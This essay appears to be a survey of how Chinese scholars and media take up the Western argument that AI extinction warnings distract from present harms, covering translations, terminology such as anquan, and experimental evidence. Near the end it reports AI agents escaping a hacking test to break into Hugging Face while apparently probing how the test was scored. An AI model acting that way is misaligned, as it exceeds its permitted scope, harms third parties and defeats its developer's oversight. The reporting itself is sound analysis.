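# How Chinese writers use the Western argument that AI extinction talk distracts from present harms

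## The Western quarrel over extinction risk and the Chinese words for it

Some artificial intelligence researchers believe that future systems could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. Such a danger is usually called an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity is wiped out or permanently loses control of its future. Other researchers, most of them in the United States and Europe, reply that these warnings draw attention away from the harm AI systems already do to identifiable people, such as defendants whom a biased program marks as dangerous or women whose faces appear in faked pornography. Many of them add that the warnings flatter the companies that build the systems. Chinese scholars and commentators have followed this quarrel, and some make similar complaints. They write in a language that usually has one word for both "safety" and "security", and the Communist Party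 supervises the press in which they publish.

### The two camps

In English the two groups are called "AI safety" and "AI ethics". According to Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, they differ mostly in emphasis. Safety researchers study what happens once machines become capable enough to compete with humanity for control, and how to keep the goals of such machines from conflicting with human ones, a problem they call alignment. Ethics researchers study issues raised by the AI that companies and governments use today, including bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property, and the energy used in training.

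The camps also have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to a list of engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Ethics research grew out of critical theory and the social study of science. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks for the social inequalities that the system has copied and spread.

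Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the divide between the two camps. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, used keywords to sort them into safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The split is probably less clean than these figures suggest. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had a mixed record, and the published percentages are exactly consistent with each other if all of those authors are left out. In that case, the 83.1% only reflects how rarely authors who keep to safety write with authors who keep to ethics, and it omits about half of the authors who published more than once.

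Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call the picture of two camps, AI safety and AI ethics, a caricature. They point out that both sides distrust the technology companies and support many of the same rules. They do accept one root difference, which is about probability. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers put the chance of this in the foreseeable future near zero. Much of the remaining disagreement, such as how urgent the matter is, who should get the money and whether the other side argues in good faith, follows from that. They also object to the labels, because using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it harms.

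### The two texts of 2023

The disagreement was some years old when two short texts brought it into the newspapers. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 31,000 people have signed. Some of the letter's proposals resembled those of AI ethics researchers, including watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits and liability for harm. But the institute also asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace it. As part of its evidence that AI poses profound risks, it cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who are prominent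 on the ethics side.

The cited researchers replied on 31 March on the site of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023), which Gebru founded. They agreed with the letter's call for watermarks, which they had proposed first, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed its sensible recommendations. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including exploited workers and stolen data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed its priorities on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They wanted instead regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring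 present harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute behind the letter.

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention misinformation or malicious use, though Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described both in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* as immediate risks that the world must grapple with at the same time.

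Critics answered the sentence in a *Scientific American* essay that called wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography the real threat. Gebru signed a separate statement against AI harms, which VentureBeat reported on in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. But Alondra Nelson, a former Biden adviser who circulated the statement, cited a working group whose members thought that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention. Häggström, who openly sympathizes with the safety side, surveyed the quarrel and found it more one-sided than he had expected, with calls for the other camp to step back from public attention coming overwhelmingly from the ethics researchers.

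### The Chinese signatories

As of 31 May 2023, TechNode, an English-language news site on Chinese technology, counted three Chinese scientists among the first few hundred people to sign the May sentence. They were Zhang Yaqin (Ya-Qin Zhang in the English list) and Zhan Xianyuan, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The center's list now also includes Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Alvin Wang Graylin, listed as China president of the electronics firm HTC.

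Zeng's career shows how poorly the Western labels fit people in China, since in Western terms he belongs to both camps. Within days of the statement, the *Global Times*, a state-owned newspaper, ran an essay by him on catastrophic risk. The author's note to Zeng (2023), *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, lists him as director of both a Center for Long-term AI and an International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, and as a member of a national AI governance committee and a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics.

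He and his colleagues had already asked what people in China made of the March letter, which some Chinese professionals had signed. For the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), 566 people filled in an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April. About 27% supported the pause as the letter proposed it, and nearly 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% were opposed, and 30% thought a pause would have no effect. Opponents mostly argued that nobody can really stop or that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, though a few said that large models were overrated and the fears therefore unfounded. In answer to another question, 91% wanted a mandatory "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for every large model in public-facing use. An online questionnaire like this cannot represent Chinese opinion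 at large, and that last question combines the concerns that divided the Western camps, so someone worried about bias and someone worried about extinction could both have answered yes.

### Anquan and its neighbours

Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, an appeal to his colleagues, the Wuhan University computer scientist Zhao (2026) separates the two with a distinction from the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that something in the surroundings, typically an attacker, does to the system. A car that misreads the road is unsafe and a car that a hacker can steer is insecure, but in Chinese both are *anquan* problems.

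Zhao's best example is the UK government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and criminal misuse. English readers could see the change of policy in the name, but the two names are the same in Chinese if "safety" and "security" are both translated in the usual way, as *anquan*. Zhao thinks Chinese researchers know the difference, but he complains that they have to work it out from context every time. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), familiar from diplomatic and public-order contexts, for security. He would leave the titles of laws and standards unchanged, and he concedes that settled usage is the strongest objection to his plan. This is one author's proposal, made in May 2026, so the distinction is unlikely to appear in texts from the preceding years.

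Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, Chinese policy can be read in very different ways. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) explains that before about 2021 senior leaders often called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and the context suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system of oversight for AI *anquan*. Sheehan concluded from the neighbouring clauses, which concern disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The official commentaries did not settle the meaning. One covered jobs and privacy, and another, in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, came closer to the Western sense of AI safety. Where the context leaves the meaning unclear, Sheehan writes "safety/security".

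Sometimes a document uses *anquan* in both senses and a third. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a Chinese technical standard on the *anquan* of generative AI. Its drafters tell companies to be wary of models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, abilities that feature in Western extinction scenarios. They also list, as main *anquan* risks, content that incites subversion of state power or damages the nation's image. A call for more work on AI *anquan* could therefore appeal to researchers who fear extinction, network engineers and censors.

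Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured how often words appear together in official AI texts of 2023 to 2025 from the European Union, the United States and China, on a scale where 0 means no more often than by chance and 1 means always together. *Anquan* was the best-connected term in the Chinese texts, and its closest neighbour was "stability", at 0.24. The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.52) in the European texts and "robustness" (0.38) in the American ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are using the same vocabulary to regulate different things. The Chinese figure is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because "testing" and "rights" are almost as close to *anquan* as "stability" is (both 0.23), and because the method exempts certain anchor words, including "safety", from the pruning of weak links, which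 may raise their connectedness. The contrast with Europe does hold up, as the European texts link safety closely to health, in the way product law does.

The other terms cause less trouble. "AI ethics" is 人工智能伦理 (*rengong zhineng lunli*), which is not confused with *anquan*. In an October 2023 announcement, Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang Yaqin heads, used 人工智能安全 for the subject of an international dialogue he had helped to convene and 人工智能伦理 for Zeng's research centre. "Alignment" is 对齐 (*duiqi*), literally "lining up". For "existential risk", Wasil and Durgin searched under 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*), or "survival risk". Translators also write 存在性风险, which is closer to "existence" in the philosophical sense, and news reports on the May sentence tend to use 灭绝 (*miejue*), "extinction". A search for Chinese replies to the Western debate that uses only one of these three terms will miss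 some.

### Who speaks in China, and under what limits

Technology executives often dominate the debate on AI policy in the United States. Sheehan observes that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape the debate in their country, and that academics fill the government's advisory bodies. The most prominent voices in China are therefore senior AI scientists such as Zhang, Zeng and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Several of them take extreme risk seriously and have signed joint warnings with Western colleagues at a series of meetings. Tsinghua University reported on the fifth and most recent in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. University philosophers and lawyers write mainly for academic journals, which are the likeliest place to find citations of Western critics. Think tanks and state-backed laboratories publish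 policy papers. In 2024, for example, the Shanghai AI Lab and influential policy advisers co-wrote a report asking governments to fund safety research as a public good. State media such as *People's Daily* and the *Global Times* print both official commentary and signed essays by scholars. Technology media are the quickest to report Western controversies, often without taking a side.

Many of these writers use the term discourse power (话语权, *huayuquan*), the ability to set the concepts and agenda by which others must argue. A Chinese author who says that the West holds discourse power over AI means that people elsewhere have to discuss the technology in terms Westerners chose, perhaps including "existential risk".

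All of them write under censorship. The rules that Wasil and Durgin quote apply to AI services, whose operators must suspend a user after three illegal or "unhealthy" inputs in a row, or five in a day. People who write about AI face older and less explicit limits. Journals, publishers and news sites need state permission to operate, and editors reject, and platforms delete, what they expect the authorities to dislike. DAIR's list of people whom AI harms includes migrants at "digital border walls" and women forced to wear particular clothing, and in both cases the harm comes largely from the state. A scholar in Beijing can safely cite such examples from abroad but would run a risk by adding domestic ones. If a Chinese article on present harms leaves out police surveillance, its author may think the matter unimportant or may have omitted it to get published, and readers can seldom tell which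 from the text alone. Criticism of American companies carries no such risk, so it is likely to be more prominent in print than in private opinion. An essay in a state newspaper is also not the same as policy. Zeng's essay on catastrophic risk in the *Global Times* shows that the paper's editors considered the subject fit to publish in June 2023.

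## What counts as Chinese use of a Western critique

A Chinese author who complains that talk of extinction hides real problems may have taken the argument from a Western critic or reached it independently, and the resulting articles can look much the same. Claims about influence therefore depend on how much evidence of borrowing a text contains. The strongest evidence is citation, where a Chinese author names a Western critic as an authority. Next is translation, where someone translates or republishes the critic's own text. Hosting, where a Chinese outlet gives space to a Western sceptic, is weaker. The weakest is resemblance, where a Chinese author makes the same argument but shows no sign of having read the critics.

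This order concerns only borrowing, not influence. A popular essay that cites nobody may shape opinion in China more than a footnote in a law review does.

### Citation

A citation counts if the author names the critic, refers to a work that readers can find, and relies on it for the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms or are hype. The last condition excludes citations of the critics' other work. Gebru and Mitchell also wrote influential papers on how to document datasets and models, and a Chinese engineer who cites those is borrowing a method rather than the critique. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, did well-known work on privacy, but he also helped to write a direct reply to the extinction statement of May 2023. In that essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest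 risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. A Chinese author's citation would count if it cited this essay with approval, but not if it cited Narayanan on privacy.

The author also has to agree with the critic. A journalist who reports what Gebru thought of the pause letter has not adopted her argument, and neither has a scholar who quotes her in order to disagree. Both cases are still worth recording as evidence that the argument reached China.

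Four searches found no Chinese text that meets these conditions for an explicit citation. One search was for Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres and TESCREAL, their acronym for a group of futurist ideologies that includes longtermism. The others were for three Chinese commentators who seemed likely to know the Western debate: Hu Yong (胡泳), who teaches journalism at Peking University; Duan Weiwen (段伟文), a philosopher of technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences; and Fang Xingdong (方兴东), a long-time commentator on the internet industry.

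The zero result is weak evidence, because Chinese journal articles sit mostly in subscription databases and a general web search often misses what is in their reference lists. Hu, Duan and Fang have each published a great deal, and any of them may have discussed the Western critics at length in an article that these searches did not reach. Their positions on the distraction argument are unknown for now and can be established only from their own texts.

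Even a clear citation would show only that the author knew the argument and found the critic's name useful. The author may already have held the same view. A scholar who distrusts Silicon Valley has good reason to quote an American who distrusts it too, because readers will find an American critic persuasive. Nor would the citation show that the author accepts the critic's other views. A Chinese author could cite Gebru's institute against OpenAI and leave out its objections to state surveillance.

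### Translation

Researchers who cite a translation need to identify the original, the translator, the publisher, the publication date and the intended readers. They also need to compare the translation with the original, since a publisher may cut passages. A translation proves that the critic's words exist in Chinese, but not that anyone read them, that the translator agrees with them, or that an official approved of them.

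The Chinese version of a Torres essay on longtermism shows why each of these facts matters. The original, *Understanding 'longtermism'* (Torres, 2022), appeared in the American online magazine *Salon* on 20 August 2022. It attacks the movement through its leading figures, including Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher William MacAskill and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. According to the Chinese file, the translator consulted the original on 4 September 2022, so the work began within about two weeks of publication. The translator signs as 許顓頊 (Xu Zhuanxu), which may be a pen name, since Zhuanxu is a legendary emperor. The signature is in traditional characters, but the translation is in simplified characters, the script of mainland China.

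The file names no publisher, journal or commissioning body. It is hosted on Cargo, a service for building personal websites, alongside the same person's other translations, all of trans and queer theory, which suggest who the readers were. In a note to *We Are All Nonbinary* (Amin, 2022), the translator explains why the headline differs from the original title on Douban (豆瓣), a Chinese social network where people review books and films and post essays. The translator feared that the English title would sound like a slogan used by opponents of trans people. Another note, to the introduction to *Transgender Marxism* (Gleeson and O'Rourke, 2021), warns that Douban's formatting will lose the italics in the references. In a third, the translator explains that they translated *Žižek's Trans/gender Trouble* (Gossett, 2016) out of disgust at how Chinese-language academics fawn on the philosopher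 Slavoj Žižek.

The Torres file has no such note and does not mention Douban. The most likely explanation is that one person translated the essay on their own initiative for the same circle of readers, but this is an inference from the neighbouring files. There is no sign that a Chinese press, university or government body was involved. The translation shows that somebody who reads Chinese thought the essay worth a great deal of work, but it is very weak evidence about Chinese scholarship.

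The essay also contains less of the distraction argument than Torres's name would suggest, but it does describe the reasoning that the argument attacks. In Torres's account, MacAskill compares the 1.3 billion people who now live in poverty with 10^45 digital people who might one day live in computer simulations. The expected value of helping each group is its size multiplied by the chance of helping it. If every life counts the same, any action with more than about a 1.3 × 10^-36 chance of bringing the 10^45 into being is worth more than certain help for the 1.3 billion. Torres infers that longtermists will put the needs of poor people last, and adds that the movement behind them has 46.1 billion dollars in committed funding. This claim about attention and money could easily be turned against warnings of extinction from AI.

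But Torres does not use it that way. The dangers the essay takes from Bostrom are nuclear war, pandemics, runaway climate change, the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living, and the worry that less intelligent people will have more children. AI appears mainly in MacAskill's suggestion that artificial researchers could keep technology advancing if the human population shrinks. The essay came out three months before ChatGPT and nine months before the extinction statement. A Chinese reader would have learned from it to distrust longtermists, but would have found nothing about rules for AI or people harmed by biased algorithms.

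Some of the argument also changes in Chinese. Torres stresses that MacAskill retreated from calling the far future "the key priority" to calling it "a key priority". Chinese has no articles, so the translator translates "the" as 那 ("that") and "a" as 一个 ("one"), and adds the English in brackets. The translator does this with most important phrases, and elsewhere calls the method mechanical and stiff. The translation is hard to read, but a reader with some English can check it line by line.

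The translation also transliterates names inconsistently. Bostrom is both 波斯特罗姆 and 博斯特罗姆, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead is both 贝克斯特德 and 贝克斯特姆. A search for one spelling of a critic's name can therefore miss a text that discusses the critic at length. The translation renders "existential risk" as 存在风险, which differs slightly from the two renderings common elsewhere. 长期主义, "longtermism", is also a popular Chinese phrase for patient investing and long-range business strategy, so a search for it returns many articles unrelated to Bostrom.

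### Books, journals and technology media

Commercial publishing would leave a clearer trail, because a Chinese edition has a publisher, a date and a named translator, and usually gives the author's name one settled spelling. Five English-language books are the obvious candidates:

| Author | Book | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cathy O'Neil | *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) | Scoring programs in lending, hiring and policing |
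| Kate Crawford | *Atlas of AI* (2021) | The minerals, labour and data that AI consumes |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | *AI Snake Oil* (2024) | Which AI products work and which do not |
| Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | *The AI Con* (2025) | Hype about AI and who profits from it |
| Karen Hao | *Empire of AI* (2025) | OpenAI and the people its growth affects |

I have not checked which of the five have Chinese editions, or who published them and when. Their absence from the count of translations is therefore not evidence that they are untranslated or that Chinese readers cannot get them.

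When someone does check, the place of publication and the subject of each book will both matter. Editors at a licensed publisher have approved any mainland edition and may have shortened it. A Taiwan edition is probably complete, but mainland readers cannot simply buy it in a shop. O'Neil wrote seven years before the extinction statement, so a Chinese author who cites her on unfair credit scores is borrowing an account of present harms, not the argument that extinction talk distracts from them. *AI Snake Oil* and *The AI Con* both deal directly with predictions of catastrophe, so Chinese editions of those two would be much better evidence that the argument itself had reached Chinese readers.

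In journal articles, the notes are the place to check for use of these particular critics, because general familiarity with Western thought is easily mistaken for it. One example is *加速主義* (2026), whose title means "accelerationism". It grew out of a forum on the legal philosophy of AI regulation held in Hong Kong in October 2025, and appeared in June 2026 in *Twenty-First Century*, a bimonthly from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. It opens with the old quarrel about whether machines can think, placing Descartes and Michael Polanyi on the human side and Leibniz and Herbert Simon on the other. None of them took part in the dispute over extinction warnings. The rest of the title raises the question of whether accelerationism is a "Washington Consensus 2.0" for the digital age. That is a criticism of an American ideology, but it cannot count as a criticism of the people who sign extinction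 warnings, who usually oppose the accelerationists' wish for faster AI development.

Technology media probably reach the most readers, and they are the hardest channel to assess. They often take no side, so a report of a Western dispute usually shows only that the names and claims were available in Chinese by the date it was published. That date helps in judging whether a later author could have known them. The report is evidence of use only if its author, or someone who quotes it, adopts the critics' position.

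### Hosting

When a Chinese outlet publishes a Western sceptic, the useful facts are the byline, affiliation, language, edition and any disclaimer. In January 2026 the Hong Kong edition of *China Daily*, a state-owned English-language newspaper, ran *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’* (Edesess, 2026), an opinion article against people who predict that AI will destroy humanity. The article criticises an "extraordinary level of hype" and the recent bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Michael Edesess, who wrote it, is a mathematician and economist with an adjunct post at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The newspaper adds that his views do not necessarily reflect its own.

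Edesess bases his argument on how language models work. They learn from an enormous quantity of text which words are likely to follow which. His main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Commentators took this as a sign of misalignment, meaning that the system had done something its makers did not intend. Edesess replies that the internet is full of romance novels, that Roose had asked about dark desires, and that the chatbot produced the sort of words that follow such a question in those novels. In his view, it did what its makers designed it to do. He thinks the doomers go wrong when they read a hidden will into this behaviour and conclude that a more intelligent system would be deadly.

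Showing that a chatbot followed its design does not answer the safety researchers, because a system that engages in reward hacking is also following its design. Edesess also leaves out the further training that companies give chatbots after the stage he describes, which they use to discourage replies of this kind. And by his own account, Microsoft could not explain the episode to Roose.

Edesess's argument has little to do with the Western ethics researchers, and he cites none of them. He makes half of the hype argument, that the warnings exaggerate, but not the other half, that they serve the companies. He ends by asking for a focus on "realistic risks" without saying which ones. He mentions a present harm, the suicide of a teenager whom a chatbot had encouraged, but only as one of the stories from which doomers extrapolate. An ethics researcher would be more likely to treat that death as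 a reason to regulate chatbots now. Edesess uses the explanation of how chatbots work to conclude that their responses are predictable and "not inherently dangerous".

The article is therefore an example of a state-owned newspaper hosting a sceptic, but not the distraction argument. It is a limited example even of that. The note on the author gives his university post and fields but not his nationality, and the main Western thing about him is his references to an American podcast, newspaper and software company. Because the article is in English, it is little evidence of what readers on the mainland encounter. Its publication does not establish a government position, and neither did the publication of Zeng's essay in the *Global Times*.

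### Resemblance

Most Chinese texts on the subject probably belong here, and they are also the easiest to over-interpret. A text can be placed here with confidence only after checking that its argument matches the Western one and that its notes cite none of the Western critics. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), an article by Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, is placed here provisionally because its notes have not been checked. It opens with Hinton warning a Shanghai conference that AI may threaten human survival, and finds a "profound paradox" behind the audience's apparent agreement.

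A lack of citations does not prove that an author had the idea independently. Chinese newspapers and magazines often print essays without references, and an author may have picked up the argument from a news report, a podcast or a colleague and forgotten where. Resemblance alone shows only that similar arguments exist in China and the West.

Besides borrowing and independent discovery, a third explanation is that both sides have read the same older books. Chen (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理*, an article on governance in the age of AI, starts from the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber distinguished doing something because one values it in itself from choosing the most efficient means to an end, and Chen notes that the Frankfurt School, a group of Western Marxists, later took up the distinction. Chen worries about lost jobs, "technofeudalism" and people becoming alienated from their own humanity,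 and ends by calling for a move beyond both technological utopia and stories of doomsday. A Western ethics researcher might agree with nearly all of this, but that agreement could come from shared sources. Much ethics research draws on critical theory, which comes from the Frankfurt School, and anyone who has been through a Chinese university is familiar with Marx's account of alienation. Two authors who start from Weber and Marx can easily arrive at similar complaints about AI without having read each other.

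The same caution applies when an essay's subject is close to Torres's. In June 2023 *Twenty-First Century* published *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* ("Transhumans, posthumans and the possible alienation of man"), an essay on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. It describes a small elite that longs to emigrate into space or into virtual worlds, and suggests that historians of space travel may remember 2021 as the year of the billionaires. Torres had attacked much the same ambitions ten months earlier, and by June 2023 the Chinese translation already existed or was under way. The timing makes borrowing possible, but the billionaires' flights were widely reported in 2021, and a writer could have noticed them without reading Torres.

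Finally, a text can express concern about present harms without making the Western critique, which also claims that attention to extinction takes something away from the people AI hurts today. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences makes no such claim in a long essay that Ding summarised in English in *The Bostrom of China?*. Zhao has four near-term worries: the choices self-driving cars must make, unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. He also treats superintelligence as an existential risk in its own right and proposes conditions for surviving it, including a kind of self-destruct device for any system that tries to rewrite its own program. Counting every Chinese list of present harms as an echo of Gebru would wrongly include Zhao, who takes seriously the danger she thinks is a distraction.

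The comparison with Bostrom in the newsletter's title should not count as evidence either. Ding was then a graduate student at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and he was using a familiar philosopher to explain an unfamiliar one. Foreigners often use such labels when writing about Chinese thinkers, and the labels can suggest a Western influence that nothing in the Chinese text supports.

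## The claim that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

A Chinese author can take over one part of the distraction argument and leave the rest, so it helps to separate the parts first. Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. AI systems already do documented harm to identifiable people.
2. Human extinction from AI is speculative.
3. Regulators, researchers, journalists and the public have limited attention and money, so whatever they give to extinction comes out of what they would have given to present harms.
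4. Therefore warnings of extinction cost the people whom AI already harms.

The first two steps only rank present harms above extinction. The accusation also depends on the claim about limited attention, an empirical claim about how institutions and audiences behave. Critics have asserted it more often than they have tested it.

### How Western critics make the case

Alex Hanna, the research director of DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender make this argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in *Scientific American*. The harms they list include discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care; hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English; and wage theft through software that manages workers. They also describe the repetitive and often traumatic work of contractors who label data so that chatbots avoid toxic output.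 They argue that extinction is speculative because a model like ChatGPT produces fluent text without understanding it, much like a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that answers every question with a stock phrase. They regard the corporate papers that claim more for these systems as junk science, partly because OpenAI does not disclose its training data and outsiders cannot check the results.

Hanna and Bender's essay establishes present harms much better than it establishes that extinction warnings distract from them. They write that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example is a meeting in the summer of 2023, when AI executives promised President Biden some voluntary measures against "the most significant sources of AI risks", which Hanna and Bender take as a hint at the apocalypse. They do not name a rule on wage theft or wrongful arrest that regulators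 dropped or postponed because they were focused on extinction.

Four computer scientists, one of them a vice president at Google, defend the claim about limited attention most fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, *Noema*, 2023). They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. They also argue that public discussion tends to gather around one subject because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which has happened before and could kill everyone, yet humanity spends little on that risk because climate change is more pressing. They add that even a regulator with plenty of time might write the wrong rules. A law designed to stop a hypothetical superintelligence, for instance by limiting the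 release of open-source models, could hinder transparency or help a monopoly.

Richards and colleagues are more moderate than Hanna and Bender. They want some research on extinction to continue and object only to making it a global priority. They also concede that talk of rogue superintelligence could be useful because it draws the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety in general. This concession is significant because, if frightening talk leads legislators to look at AI, they may be more willing to listen to people with present complaints.

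Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, give a different argument that extinction warnings crowd out attention to present harms. The paper is undated but cites sources from as late as August 2025. They accept that near-term and long-term work could inform each other, but argue that this breaks down when people use the longtermist arithmetic Torres described, because even a 1% chance of extinction then outweighs any present harm. The two perspectives are then "structurally at odds", since one will always override the other.

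Müller and Spielkamp's objection is sound against longtermists and the funders who follow them, but it does not apply to everyone who signed the extinction statement. Many people who fear extinction think AI may kill everyone now alive. They can find that alarming without considering future generations, and can weigh it against wrongful arrests as they would weigh any other harms.

### What is documented and what is speculative

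Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI already does harm, and the organisers of the extinction statement acknowledged it. They disagree about which harms to count. Richards and colleagues call the carbon emissions from training and running AI minuscule compared with those of computing as a whole, while DAIR's researchers have long treated AI's energy use as a serious harm. Some of the harms cited are also partly forecasts. Wrongful arrests have been documented, but Hanna and Bender's 2023 claim that synthetic text will make trustworthy sources ever harder to find was a prediction, though a reasonable one.

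Calling extinction risk "speculative" can mean that nobody has ever observed human extinction, which is necessarily true, or that it is improbable or far off, which needs an argument. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how the public assesses risk, discusses a *Nature* editorial that dismissed extinction talk as fearmongering and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger purely hypothetical. The paper's title suggests a different standard, by which people need less evidence to investigate a possible disaster seriously the larger it is. The lack of precedent would then be a reason for more inquiry.

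Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive until robots could run the whole economy, from mining to shipping. They say that getting there would take a long time and that people could intervene at each step. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues answer that these chances to intervene would be of little use once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people and acquire resources without anyone knowingly helping it. Their reply assumes abilities that no existing system has, just as Richards and colleagues assume that people would notice in time to intervene.

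An event in July 2026 bears on both assumptions. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant them to stay inside the test. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and investigated the case, hundreds of agents took part, and they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face made the attack public several days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

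The incident does not resemble extinction, and METR's account gives no reason to think that the agents wished anyone harm. But it was a loss of control, since the agents went where their developer had meant them not to go, and it also belongs on the list of present harms because it had an identifiable victim. Hugging Face was Margaret Mitchell's employer in 2023, when she objected to the pause letter. The comparison with a Magic 8 Ball does not fit a system that can plan and carry out a break-in. Hanna and Bender could still fairly reply that a company ran a dangerous test behind weak barriers, and that talk of what "the agents" wanted shields the people responsible. The incident only partly supports the argument by Richards and colleagues about checkpoints, because people did notice and step in, but the victim noticed first.

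After July 2026, critics can still call extinction speculative, but they can no longer place all loss of control in the distant future, as Richards and colleagues did with rogue superintelligence in 2023. A writer who repeats the distraction argument now has to specify whether it refers to extinction or loss of control.

### The evidence on crowding out

The most direct test of this claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the survey platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second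 group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in the content they read.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question combined two others, so they also asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The P values are corrected for the number of tests, and values below 0.05 are usually taken to rule out chance.

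| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (P < 0.01) | | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 (P = 0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
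| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

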